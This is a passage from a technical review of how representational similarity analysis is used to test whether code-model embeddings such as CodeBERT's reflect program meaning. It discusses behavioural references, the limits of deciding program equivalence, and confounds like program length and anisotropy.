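> K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √[ K(T₁, T₁) · K(T₂, T₂) ]

and the distance is 1 − K′. Take the expression `x + 1`, with a root whose three children stand for the variable, the operator and the number. Each child can appear in a fragment with or without its symbol, which gives eight fragments that start at the root. The three children with their symbols make eleven. The tree for `x - 1` has six of these, so K′ is 6/11, or 0.55, and the distance is 0.45.

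Chrupała and Alishahi also discounted larger fragments. Against this reference, a network trained to rewrite arithmetic expressions in operator-first notation scored 0.53, the network that computed values scored 0.01, and an untrained network scored −0.33. They recommend measuring from the untrained baseline, which gives the rewriting network a gain of 0.86.

They then applied the method to 2,002 English sentences, replacing every word with a placeholder so that only grammar could affect the kernel. The best layer of BERT scored 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the best layer of an untrained BERT and 0.18 for word counts. Without the discount on large fragments, BERT's best layer scored 0.18 and the word counts −0.01. A tree kernel for code would require the same choices about which symbols to keep and how much weight to give large fragments, and those choices could change the scores considerably.

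Code structure is a reasonable reference for studying whether models represent structure, but a poor substitute for behaviour. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) uses it for the first purpose, testing whether data flow between two occurrences of a variable can be detected from a model's vectors. But programs that behave differently can have the same data-flow graph. Changing `s += i` to `s -= i` leaves the graph as it was, because the new value of `s` still depends on the old value and on `i`. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) compared two route-planning programs that differed only in calling `argmin` or `argmax`. One always travels to the nearest unvisited place and the other to the farthest. Their tree similarity and data-flow similarity were both 1.0, so adding a data-flow graph to the reference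 would not distinguish them.

Jangra and Muresan tested whether a graph that combines control flow and data flow can identify similar algorithms in 100 pairs of solutions. As the reference, they used the combined verdicts of six large language models. The graph scored a pair judged similar above a pair judged different 65.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A code embedding model did slightly better, at 70.9%. The verdicts are not ground truth either, but these results suggest that a program graph can be a worse guide to the algorithm than the embeddings it is supposed to assess. *Graph Construction and Matching for Imperative Programs using Neural and Structural Methods* (2026) combines graphs with a neural network to compare every program in a collection with every other. This produces a matrix in the right form for RSA, but the reference then depends on a learned model again.

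### Outputs on chosen inputs

The most direct way to find out what a program does is to run it. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a semantic space this way to study how well neural networks write unfamiliar programs. They generated about 7 million arithmetic programs, each of which takes a number x and applies up to six operations, such as addition, division or sine. They ran each program on evenly spaced inputs and collected its outputs in a vector, then subtracted the vector's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They compressed the resulting vectors to 32 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The semantic distance between two programs is the Euclidean distance between their compressed vectors.

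Voigt and colleagues judged equivalence separately from distance, counting two programs as equivalent if their outputs match on every tested input. Programs that are not equivalent can still be at distance 0. For example, standardising removes the factor of two between `x` and `x + x`. This was deliberate, because they wanted the distance to reflect the shape of a function's curve and not its size.

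They also built a syntactic space from small pieces of the programs' syntax trees, and the two spaces gave different results for the same kind of network. The success rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when the test programs lay outside the syntactic region used for training, but stayed at 13.1% when they lay outside the semantic region. Measuring novelty only by behaviour would have missed the difficulty with unfamiliar syntax.

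This approach works well because every program in the study takes one number and returns one number. The inputs and outputs of contest programs vary more. If one program takes a list of prices and another takes a map of a maze, there is no common input on which to compare them.

### A faulty sum

Three small programs show how much the references can differ. Each takes a list of numbers. The first returns the sum, the second is meant to return the sum but skips the last element, and the third returns the maximum.

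| Input | Correct sum | Faulty sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| [4] | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| [5, 5] | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| [2, 7] | 9 | 2 | 7 |

A simple behavioural distance is the share of inputs on which two programs return different outputs. The faulty sum is wrong on every input, so its distance from the correct sum is 1. The maximum is right only for [4], so its distance from the correct sum is 0.75. If the faulty sum were submitted to the same problem as the correct one, the two would be at distance 0 under the description reference, and the maximum would be further away. Standardising the four outputs and taking Euclidean distances, as Voigt and colleagues do before compression, gives a third set of results.

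| Pair | Description | Share of differing outputs | Standardised outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum and faulty sum | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Correct sum and maximum | above 0 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| Faulty sum and maximum | above 0 | 0.5 | 2.76 |

The description reference correctly reflects that the faulty program is meant to compute a sum. Someone searching a code base for functions that add up lists, perhaps to find bugs in them, would want the two programs close together. But the zero would be the same for an empty file. A developer who reused the faulty function, believing it was equivalent to the correct one, would also get a wrong answer for all four lists.

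The share of differing outputs reflects the failure, but it counts all wrong answers equally and does not capture that the fault is a single slip in the code. By this measure, the maximum is closer than the faulty sum to the correct sum only because the inputs include a one-element list, for which the maximum and the correct sum must agree. The faulty sum and the maximum are the closest pair because, by coincidence, 1 + 2 equals 3 and the list [5, 5] repeats its largest number.

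Standardising the outputs puts the faulty sum nearer to the correct one because the two programs' results tend to rise and fall together. That seems closer to a programmer's judgement, but the same procedure would give a distance of 0 between the correct sum and a function that always returned the sum plus 100. The two behavioural columns use the same programs and inputs but rank the three pairs in opposite orders, so a model that matched one perfectly would score −1 against the other.

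### Comparing the steps

Outputs also don't show how a program reached its answer. Zhang and Lu propose comparing the intermediate solutions that programs produce, such as the partly sorted list after each step of a sorting program. Their method, BehaveSim, aligns two sequences of these solutions, even if one is longer, adds up the differences between the aligned solutions, and averages the result over many inputs. They tested it on pairs of programs chosen to separate similarity in code, results and steps. The table gives average similarities, where 1 means identical.

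| Type of pair | Syntax trees | Outputs | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, same results, different steps | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different results, different steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same results, same steps | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different code, same results, different steps | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Comparing syntax trees rated programs with different results as more similar than two versions of the same algorithm. Comparing outputs could not distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort. BehaveSim identified the shared algorithms, but among programs with similar code and different steps, it rated pairs with different results as more alike than pairs with the same results. BehaveSim measures the steps a program takes, so a researcher who cares about correct answers would still need to compare outputs.

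BehaveSim also requires the programs to work on the same problem, because there is no meaningful distance between a partly sorted list and a partly planned route. It could supply a reference matrix for a hundred sorting programs, but not for a hundred programs that each solve a different problem.

### Tests and the limits of equivalence

Any behavioural reference requires someone to choose inputs and run the programs on them, which brings back the testing that RSA was meant to avoid. The choice of inputs can decide the result. A sum and a maximum are indistinguishable on lists with one element, and the faulty sum is always right on lists that end in zero. *Complexity-based code embeddings* (2026) notes more generally that representations based on execution depend heavily on the number and diversity of the runs. The testing is still less work than in an extrinsic evaluation, because the researcher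 runs a fixed set of programs once and can then use the matrix for any number of models, including encoder-only ones.

More inputs can reduce the risk of a misleading match but cannot remove it. One differing output proves that two programs are not equivalent, whereas no finite number of matching outputs proves that they are equivalent on infinitely many inputs. Nor can a cleverer method of analysis always settle the matter, because program equivalence is undecidable in general. The proof takes any program `p` that needs no input and asks whether these two functions are equivalent:

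```python
def g(n):
    p()
    return 0
```

```python
def h(n):
    return 0
```

Both functions return 0 for every input if `p` finishes, but `g` never returns if `p` runs forever. A checker that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Voigt and colleagues name this result as one obstacle to extending their semantic space to Python or C++. Merrill and colleagues gave their idealised learner an oracle that always correctly reported whether two expressions had the same value, but no program could serve as that oracle for a language like Python or C++.

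Equivalence is still decidable in some restricted languages, and a researcher can check it exhaustively when there are few possible inputs and every program terminates. But even a perfect checker would only sort pairs of programs into equivalent and not equivalent. To use RSA, a researcher must also determine whether a faulty summing program is closer to a correct one than a program that finds the maximum is, and the formal semantics of a programming language does not define that ordering.

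## The CodeBERT experiment on layers, fine-tuning and input

Naik and colleagues used the most convenient of these references, embedded task descriptions, to study one model, CodeBERT. They asked which of its layers best reflect what programs mean, how fine-tuning changes this, and whether giving the model a program's description along with the code helps. Scores were low before fine-tuning, higher after a little training on code search, and highest when the model also received the description. Each result can plausibly be explained without assuming that CodeBERT represents what programs compute.

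### Programs from two contest sites

The programs came from CodeNet, an IBM dataset of submissions to two contest websites, AIZU and AtCoder. According to *CodeNet* (2021), it contains 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems. The sites test submissions automatically, and 53.6% compiled and passed.

Naik and colleagues kept only the six languages in CodeBERT's pre-training data. They chose 255 test problems that had at least one correct and one incorrect submission in every language. For fine-tuning, they chose 808 problems with at least one correct submission in every language, using 708 for training and 100 for validation.

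| Programs | Go | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, correct | 22,768 | 25,438 | 9,729 | 8,103 | 25,500 | 23,658 |
| Test, incorrect | 10,482 | 22,213 | 8,846 | 6,339 | 25,322 | 15,354 |
| Training, correct | 29,557 | 62,370 | 12,377 | 10,455 | 67,337 | 45,433 |

The 25,500 correct Python programs average exactly 100 per test problem, and no other test count is higher, so the researchers probably took at most 100 submissions per problem. PHP has only about 32 correct programs per problem. The selection probably also favours popular and easier problems, because each problem needed a successful solution in all six languages. The researchers used the incorrect programs only for a separate comparison with correct ones.

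### From programs to scores

CodeBERT produced thirteen vectors for each program, one per layer, counting the starting vectors as layer 0. BERT produced one vector for each description. Naik and colleagues do not say which BERT layer they used or how they combined CodeBERT's token vectors into one vector per program. They presumably averaged the token vectors, at least at layer 0, because they report scores for that layer. Using only the marker at the front of each input would have made the correlation undefined there, since the marker always has the same starting vector and all programs would be at distance 0 from each other.

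The default input, code-plus-text, combined the description with the program. Contest descriptions can run to several paragraphs, and CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The researchers do not say how they handled longer inputs. If they put the description first and cut off whatever did not fit, some of the vectors would reflect little of the program.

They then fine-tuned CodeBERT on code search in each language, using six amounts of training data, each double the last. They label these x1 to x32, and x0 is the model without fine-tuning. They do not give the number of examples for each label. If x32 was the whole training set, x1 was about 2,100 programs for Python but only about 330 for PHP.

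### What the scores showed

Before fine-tuning, the scores were low at every layer in every language, and no layer stood out. Naik and colleagues call the scores "consistently low", but a few paragraphs later they write that the model "does not show significantly low" grounding. This is probably a slip in the wording, because they treat the scores as low in the next sentence and in the abstract.

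Even the smallest amount of fine-tuning raised the scores considerably, mostly in the deeper layers. The scores peaked at layer 11, the second-to-last layer. The researchers conclude that developers may do better to avoid the final layer's vectors, and that a model can reach a high level of semantic grounding without a large set of code and descriptions.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with code-only input and compared layers 1, 4, 8 and 12. With both kinds of input, the scores rose at layers 8 and 12 but hardly at layers 1 and 4. Code-plus-text scores were higher and peaked after less training. Code-only scores continued to rise as the training data grew, but stayed lower.

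The heatmaps and line charts show the scores, but the text gives no numerical score for any layer or language. It gives only a relative figure, that code-plus-text input scored up to 500% higher than code-only input in languages such as Java. That is six times the code-only score, which could be a rise from 0.02 to 0.12, leaving CodeBERT's distances almost unrelated to the reference, or from 0.1 to 0.6, which would be a fairly strong match.

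### 25,500 programs but 255 descriptions

The p-values below 0.05 do not help settle the question. Naik and colleagues define their matrices over all N pairs of a program and its description. If N included every correct Python program in the test set, there were about 325 million pairs of programs (25,500 × 25,499 / 2). But these programs share 255 descriptions, which have only 32,385 distances between them. With 100 programs per problem, each of those distances appears 10,000 times in the reference matrix. The other 1.26 million pairs each contain two programs for the same problem, so the distance between their descriptions is 0.

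With 325 million pairs, even a correlation of about 0.00011 has a p-value below 0.05 under the standard formula. A permutation test would have to shuffle the 255 problems and keep each problem's programs together, because shuffling individual programs would make the chance scores cluster too closely around zero. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026), a study of brain recordings and word embeddings, attributes the narrow spread of its shuffled scores to a large sample. With CodeNet, the number of programs would overstate the effective sample size.

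The same counts reveal something about what the score measures. Pairs of programs for the same problem make up only 0.39% of all the pairs. Imagine a model that places any two solutions to the same problem closer together than any two solutions to different problems, but arranges the problems themselves in a way unrelated to BERT's. Same-problem pairs then have the lowest ranks in both lists, and the remaining ranks are unrelated. If p is the share of same-problem pairs, the Spearman correlation is approximately

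> ρ ≈ 3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.0039 × 0.9961 ≈ 0.012

This model would be nearly ideal for finding other solutions to a given problem, but its score would be close to zero because almost all of the score depends on whether the model ranks the similarities between different problems as BERT does. For example, it would need to place a problem about train routes closer to one about road maps than to one about reversing a word. If the researchers used only one program per problem, the score depended entirely on this ranking.

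### Low scores before fine-tuning

Naik and colleagues conclude that current pre-training methods do not induce semantic grounding in code models. This is hard to infer from the low scores because CodeBERT's default input included the description as well as the code. Even a model that could not interpret code could have scored well by preserving the description's meaning in its vectors. The low scores therefore show that the similarities among CodeBERT's vectors for descriptions with code did not closely match those among BERT's vectors for the descriptions alone. This mismatch may have had little to do with how well CodeBERT interpreted the code.

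Several other causes are possible. Averaging the token vectors might let a long program outweigh a short description. The two models might also arrange the same descriptions differently, in which case the problem could lie with BERT. In their study of language models, Schiekiera and colleagues used BERT's word similarities as a lexical baseline, not as the ground truth. The programs also differed from CodeBERT's training data, which consisted of GitHub functions and their documentation, whereas contest submissions are usually complete programs that read input and print an answer.

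A simple control would be to give CodeBERT only the descriptions and compute the same score. If that score was also low, the cause would be the pooling or a mismatch between the two models' representations of text, and the original result would provide little evidence about how CodeBERT represents code.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) provide independent evidence in *UniXcoder* that CodeBERT's distances are poor before fine-tuning, using a test that requires neither descriptions nor BERT. They took 11,744 Ruby, 15,594 Python and 23,530 Java functions from CodeNet, used each function as a query, and ranked the others by how similar their vectors were to the query's. They did not fine-tune any model for the task. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% if all the functions that solve the same problem as the query come first.

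| Query and results | CodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Python to Python | 14.39% | 30.15% |
| Ruby to Ruby | 13.55% | 29.05% |
| Java to Java | 7.62% | 16.12% |
| Python to Java | 0.96% | 15.07% |
| Java to Python | 0.42% | 14.53% |
| Average of all nine combinations | 4.94% | 20.45% |

CodeBERT found some of the matching programs within a language but almost none between Java and Python. Solutions to the same problem have the same purpose but look much less alike when they are written in different languages, so these results suggest that CodeBERT's distances mostly reflected form. The results agree with the general picture that Naik and colleagues give, but they do not confirm the low RSA scores, because recognising solutions to the same problem has almost no effect on those scores.

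The UniXcoder results are another reason not to generalize from CodeBERT to all pre-training methods. UniXcoder has about as many parameters as CodeBERT, but Guo and colleagues added two exercises to its pre-training. In one, the model computed two vectors for the same function, with different units randomly switched off each time, and learned to keep them close together and away from the vectors of other functions. In the other, it generated a function's comment from the code. UniXcoder's average was four times CodeBERT's, but fell from 20.45% to 12.81% when they pre-trained it without comments. CodeBERT's low scores may therefore be due to its own two pre-training exercises, which never required it to produce a useful vector for a whole program.

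### Training on something close to the test

Code search fine-tuning teaches a model to match programs with descriptions, and the RSA reference consists of distances between descriptions. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the model averages the last layer's vectors separately for the program and the query. Training then pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Naik and colleagues do not say whether they used this procedure or the classifier that Feng and colleagues used to fine-tune CodeBERT.

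The usual procedure raises RSA scores almost as a by-product. Training pulls the programs for each problem towards that problem's description. Suppose two problems both ask for the shortest route through a town, and their descriptions have similar vectors. The two groups of programs then end up close together as well. If CodeBERT and BERT roughly agree on which descriptions are similar, the distances between programs will come to resemble the reference.

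CodeBERT could match a program to its description using what the program computes, or using a variable called `dist` and an output string such as `"Yes"`. Either would bring the program closer to the right description and raise the score, so this argument holds in both cases. The 255 test problems were probably not among the 808 used for fine-tuning. If so, the rise shows that CodeBERT had learned a way of matching code with text that works on new problems.

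Fine-tuning can greatly improve code search. Shi and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank for CodeBERT of 0.001 before fine-tuning and 0.694 afterwards. *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?* (2024) attributes the model's weakness at search without fine-tuning to embeddings that pre-training had not adapted to the task. Despite the score of 0.001, the earlier vectors may still have contained useful information, because search with a text query also requires programs and queries to share a space.

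A trained probe can help distinguish new information from rearranged information. Shi and colleagues tested UniXcoder on 104 problems with 500 C or C++ solutions each. They trained a linear map to bring solutions to the same problem together, and measured how well it retrieved them. They then trained a probe to predict each program's cyclomatic complexity, which is calculated from the control-flow graph and increases with the number of branches.

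| Property | Random vectors | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on code search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem (mean average precision) | 46.10% | 73.25% | 71.55% |
| Cyclomatic complexity (accuracy) | 34.80% | 89.80% | 62.20% |

Code search training did not make solutions to the same problem easier to identify with a probe in UniXcoder. If CodeBERT behaves similarly, its higher RSA scores could come mainly from moving existing information into the directions that determine distances. That would help a search tool, but it would not mean that the model had learned more about what programs do. The comparison is indirect because UniXcoder started from better vectors and was fine-tuned on Python, not C or C++.

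The large fall for complexity suggests that whether fine-tuning appears to help could also depend on the reference. Against a reference built from control-flow graphs, the same training might leave the RSA score unchanged or lower it. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found a similar dependence in natural language. The score on a probe for phrase structure rose by 4.35 points after they trained BERT to analyse the grammatical links between words, but fell by 2.18 points after they trained it to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. They attribute a related gain, on a probe for grammatical trees, to the close match between the training task and what the probe measures.

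### Where meaning is, or where training changes the model

Naik and colleagues concluded from the rise in the deeper layers that semantic grounding is localised there. But fine-tuning often changes the deeper layers most, whatever the task. Merchant and colleagues used RSA to compare BERT with fine-tuned versions of it, using the vectors of 5,000 tokens at each layer. The differences were mainly in the top layers for question answering and logical inference, but began around layer 5 for grammatical analysis.

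Shi and colleagues did the same for UniXcoder with 5,000 pieces of code and five tasks, including search, code generation and finding functions that do the same thing. The correlation between the distances before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.95 in the bottom five layers and above 0.8 in the bottom nine. In the top layer it was 0.5 or lower for every task except code completion. This use of RSA measures only how much a layer has changed, so it needs no reference for meaning.

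If fine-tuning also left CodeBERT's early layers almost unchanged, their RSA scores could not have risen much, even if those layers already contained a good deal of information about meaning. The rise in scores may therefore mostly show which layers fine-tuning changed. Naik and colleagues found no layer that stood out before fine-tuning, when this explanation does not apply. Shi and colleagues also let their probe for solutions to the same problem use all of UniXcoder's layers at once, and found no significant difference in how much each layer contributed.

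They then froze some layers during fine-tuning so that training could not change them. UniXcoder's mean reciprocal rank on Python search was 0.720 with no layers frozen, 0.718 with the bottom nine frozen, and 0.694 with the bottom eleven frozen. The frozen layers must already have supplied nearly everything the top layers needed for the task, though not necessarily in a form that would produce a high RSA score.

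If the fine-tuning followed Feng and colleagues, it may explain the peak at layer 11. In their version, the last layer's marker vector only has to indicate whether a program and a description match. Every program in the RSA test came with its own description, so the right answer was the same for every input. The last layer could then lose some of the differences between problems that layer 11 still had. This is a guess, and the peak itself is uncertain because Naik and colleagues don't estimate how much the scores would vary with other problems. Finding the peak in several languages is limited evidence, since all six languages share the same 255 problems and descriptions. A developer choosing a layer for a search tool would do better to compare the layers on the search task itself.

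### The same description in the input and the reference

With code-plus-text input, CodeBERT receives the same description that BERT uses to compute the reference. A model could score 1 by copying BERT's vector for the description without using the program. CodeBERT does not do this, but any information about the description in its vectors can raise the score. Scores with code-plus-text input should therefore be higher and improve after less training, even if the model processes the code in the same way.

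Naik and colleagues recognise the problem elsewhere in the study. They use code-only input when comparing correct and incorrect programs, so that cues from the text cannot help the model. But they do not apply this reasoning to the 500% figure, which they present as a gain in semantic grounding.

Two controls could show how much the code contributes. One is to score the fine-tuned model on descriptions without code. The other is to pair each description with a program for a different problem. If the scores stayed as high, the advantage of code-plus-text input would come from the text alone. If they fell, the model would be combining the two sources.

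The paper's advice to add descriptions and comments to code repositories may still be sound, because a search tool can use a description whether or not the model understands the code beside it. But many repositories have little documentation, and the code-only scores are the relevant ones for these. They are also better evidence about meaning, because the model produced its vectors without seeing the description. Fine-tuning raised the code-only scores in layers 8 and 12, so CodeBERT learned to extract something from programs that relates to their descriptions. It is unclear whether that was what the programs compute or the words they use, since programmers often name variables after the things in the problem.

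### Later work

Besides stricter references, Naik and colleagues suggest testing whether RSA scores predict how well a model performs in practice. A score that did not predict search quality would be a poor guide for choosing a layer or deciding when to stop fine-tuning, two of the uses they propose.

In the closest later study, Shi and colleagues apply RSA to code models but compare each model only with its own earlier state. Their study is a useful check on the claim about layers, but it does not repeat the comparison with descriptions. A direct replication could start from CodeNet, which is public, though the researcher would have to obtain or reconstruct the cleaned selection of problems and guess the pooling method and the fine-tuning procedure.

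The experiment also covers only one small encoder from 2020, and its results may not apply even to similar models. UniXcoder, which has the same number of layers, had much better distances before any fine-tuning. Larger models are not necessarily better either. *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?* found that large decoder-only models beat CodeBERT at search without fine-tuning, but generally did worse than UniXcoder.

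## What besides meaning moves code embeddings

Two programs can have similar embeddings because they compute similar things, but also because they are equally long, use the same variable names or have the same author. Naik and colleagues scored each programming language separately, so differences between languages could not affect any single score. They report no control for length, variable names or authorship.

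### When a property biases the score

Some influences on embeddings lower an RSA score instead of raising it. Suppose a model places programs close together when they share an author's style. If each author solved a random selection of problems, authorship is unrelated to the distances between descriptions, so style only adds noise to the model's matrix and the score falls.

A property can confound the score only if it is related to both matrices, the distances between programs and the distances between descriptions. For example, contest problems with long descriptions may tend to need long programs. If both sets of distances reflect length, the score rises even if the model has captured nothing about what the programs compute. A property that increases distances in one matrix where it decreases them in the other lowers the score.

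The same property can confound a comparison with one reference and only add noise to a comparison with another. Program length, for example, is probably related to the distances between syntax trees, because longer programs have larger trees. It should be less related to the distances between outputs, since a short program and a long one can return the same results.

### Directions that all programs share

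Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's embeddings to point in similar directions. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured it in three code models, using 7,735 correct solutions to contest problems in eleven languages. At each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be near 0. The measured average ranged across layers from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder (a small encoder-only model), 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B. In these models, a cosine similarity of 0.9 between two programs is no evidence that they have anything in common.

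RSA can tolerate a large part shared by all the vectors because it uses only the order of the distances. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part at right angles to it, with squared lengths of 9 and 1. If the individual parts of two programs have a cosine similarity of 0, the whole vectors have a similarity of 0.90, and if the individual parts have a similarity of 0.5, the whole vectors have a similarity of 0.95. The shared part moves all the similarities into a narrow band but keeps their order, so the rank correlation with the reference stays the same.

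The ranking of embeddings by similarity can change when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, often dominated similarity measures in the language models they tested. These coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. That is a particular worry for code, which is full of punctuation.

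Three short vectors show the effect. Let A be (50, 1, 0), B be (53, 1, 0) and C be (50, 0, 1). A matches B on the last two coordinates and differs from C on both. But the Euclidean distance from A to B is 3 and from A to C only 1.4, because the first coordinate has a much larger scale. Subtracting the average vector from all three leaves these distances unchanged. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes them to 2.1 and 3.0, so B is now closer to A than C is. After Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for rogue dimensions, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

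The Spearman distance in the CodeBERT study already limits this problem, but it offers no such protection against the effects of length.

### Why longer programs look more alike

Averaging token vectors brings long programs closer to the shared direction. Each token's vector has a shared part and an individual part, and the individual parts tend to cancel out as the number of tokens grows. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the size of the effect for two sequences of m and n tokens with unrelated content:

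> expected cosine similarity ≈ 1 / √[(1 + q/m)(1 + q/n)]

Here q is the average squared length of a token's individual part divided by the squared length of the shared part. Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors, with settings that make q about 41. At that value, the expected similarity of two unrelated programs is 0.33 if each has 20 tokens and 0.91 if each has 400.

This can produce a perfect RSA score even when the content of every program and description is random. For example, four programs could have 20, 50, 100 and 400 tokens, and their descriptions 40, 80, 150 and 300 tokens, with q equal to 41 for both models.

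| Pair | Program lengths | Expected similarity of programs | Description lengths | Expected similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 20, 50 | 0.42 | 40, 80 | 0.57 |
| AC | 20, 100 | 0.48 | 40, 150 | 0.62 |
| AD | 20, 400 | 0.55 | 40, 300 | 0.66 |
| BC | 50, 100 | 0.62 | 80, 150 | 0.72 |
| BD | 50, 400 | 0.71 | 80, 300 | 0.76 |
| CD | 100, 400 | 0.80 | 150, 300 | 0.83 |

The pairs are in the same order in both similarity columns, so the score for these expected values is 1. Spearman distance should behave similarly, because averaging also brings the order of a long program's coordinates closer to the shared order.

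In the example, A and B differ least in length but are the furthest apart, so similar length is not what makes the programs look alike. A researcher who controlled for the difference in length would miss the effect completely. Based on the formula, they could instead control for 1/m + 1/n, which puts the six pairs in the right order.

The formula assumes that a program's tokens are independent, which real tokens are not, but models trained on ordinary text show the same pattern. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. It rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, a model trained to produce useful embeddings, but hardly changed in mpnet, another such model.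 Such training may therefore reduce the effect of length, but does not reliably remove it.

Mitra and Kumar investigated why earlier work had found Python at the centre of code models' representations, using 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they compared how similar the Python solution was to the other three with how similar those three were to one another. In four models, the ratio between the token counts of the shortest and longest solutions explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this measure. The depth of the syntax trees and the share of common tokens explained almost no additional variation.

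In CodeLlama-7B, the three properties together explained 72% of the variation. That fell to 13% when Mitra and Kumar skipped the averaging and used CKA to compare the vectors of tokens that appeared in both programs. Because this comparison ignores everything the two programs do not share, it is a useful check on the averages but not a general replacement for them.

### One vector per program, from one layer

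A program's embedding can be the average of its token vectors or the vector of its last token alone. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains that a reason to use the last token in a decoder-only model is that no other token has access to the whole input. But the last token has to carry information from every earlier one, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token embeddings drops sharply as inputs grow longer, while averages are more stable. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), taking the average or the maximum of each coordinate gave similar results, while last-token vectors could be unstable and varied between models.

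Neither averaging token vectors nor using the final token's vector reliably prevents length from affecting similarity. Mitra and Kumar found that in CLIP, a model of images and captions, caption length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when they used the final token's vector, but less than 1% when they averaged. CLIP's embeddings are less anisotropic than those of the code models, so averaging does less harm there. Since the best choice depends on the model, a result that holds with only one kind of pooling is suspect.

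The influence of length also varies by layer. Diera and colleagues measured how closely code resembled English problem descriptions at every layer. In the two decoder-only models, this resemblance had no significant relationship to program length in the earliest layers. The relationship was strongest at layer 17 of 33 in CodeLlama and layer 23 of 29 in Qwen2.5-Coder, then weakened towards the output. If the reference is also related to length, an RSA score could peak at such a layer because of length alone. Length could also explain a peak like the one at CodeBERT's layer 11, and plotting the length correlation beside the score would test this.

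### What changes when length and anisotropy are controlled

Solutions to the same problem can differ greatly in length between programming languages. In Diera and colleagues' data, the average solution had 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust, even though they kept only the shortest accepted solution for each problem and language. They wanted to know whether one language sits at the centre of a code model's representations. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had found in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* that C# aligned best with other languages overall, narrowly ahead of related languages, and that Python aligned poorly.

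Kargaran and colleagues used a measure that is fairly robust to anisotropy. It counts a pair of matching programs as aligned only if they are more similar to each other than either is to any non-matching program in the other language, so raising all similarities equally would not change the result. But they did not control for length, which raises some similarities more than others.

Before applying any controls, Diera and colleagues found that program length was closely related to similarity. For each of eleven languages, they averaged the cosine similarity between its programs and randomly chosen English descriptions. The rank correlation between these averages and the languages' average program lengths reached a strength of 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder, but never exceeded 0.23 in StarEncoder. The 0.96 comes from eleven averages, so it does not mean that length accounts for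 nearly all the differences between individual programs. Between pairs of programming languages, the correlation between similarity and the difference in length was weaker, at 0.24 to 0.49.

They then applied two controls, mean-centring and length matching. Mean-centring subtracts the average vector of all compared items from each item's vector, so that the shared direction no longer dominates the cosine. For length matching, they kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average program lengths across languages from 6.1 to 1.6.

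With both controls, no language was at the centre in all three models. Python and Ruby were consistently close to each other, and C and C++ formed a strong pair in two of the models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest. Shared words do not explain this order, because Java had the most tokens in common with the descriptions. Kargaran and colleagues got different results, probably not only because of the controls but also because they used different programs and a different measure of alignment.

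Length matching also changes which programs a study covers. Only 23% of the Rust solutions and 38% of the Python solutions fell within the length window. The Rust programs that were kept were unusually short and the Python programs unusually long, so the results may not hold for typical code in either language.

### Renamed and translated programs

A more direct way to separate form from meaning is to change only the form. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They paired each function with a copy whose variable names were replaced with random strings of two to seven characters, and kept the copy only if it still passed its tests. They also paired functions that solved the same problem in different languages (C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript). Similarity was consistently high for both kinds of pair in layers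 8 to 15 of the Llama model and layers 31 to 43 of the Qwen model.

Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict each token's role in the syntax tree, such as part of a loop or a calculation. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, then rose again towards the output. They call the layers that combine high similarity with low accuracy on syntax "concept layers", and argue that these layers represent a program's logic independently of its language.

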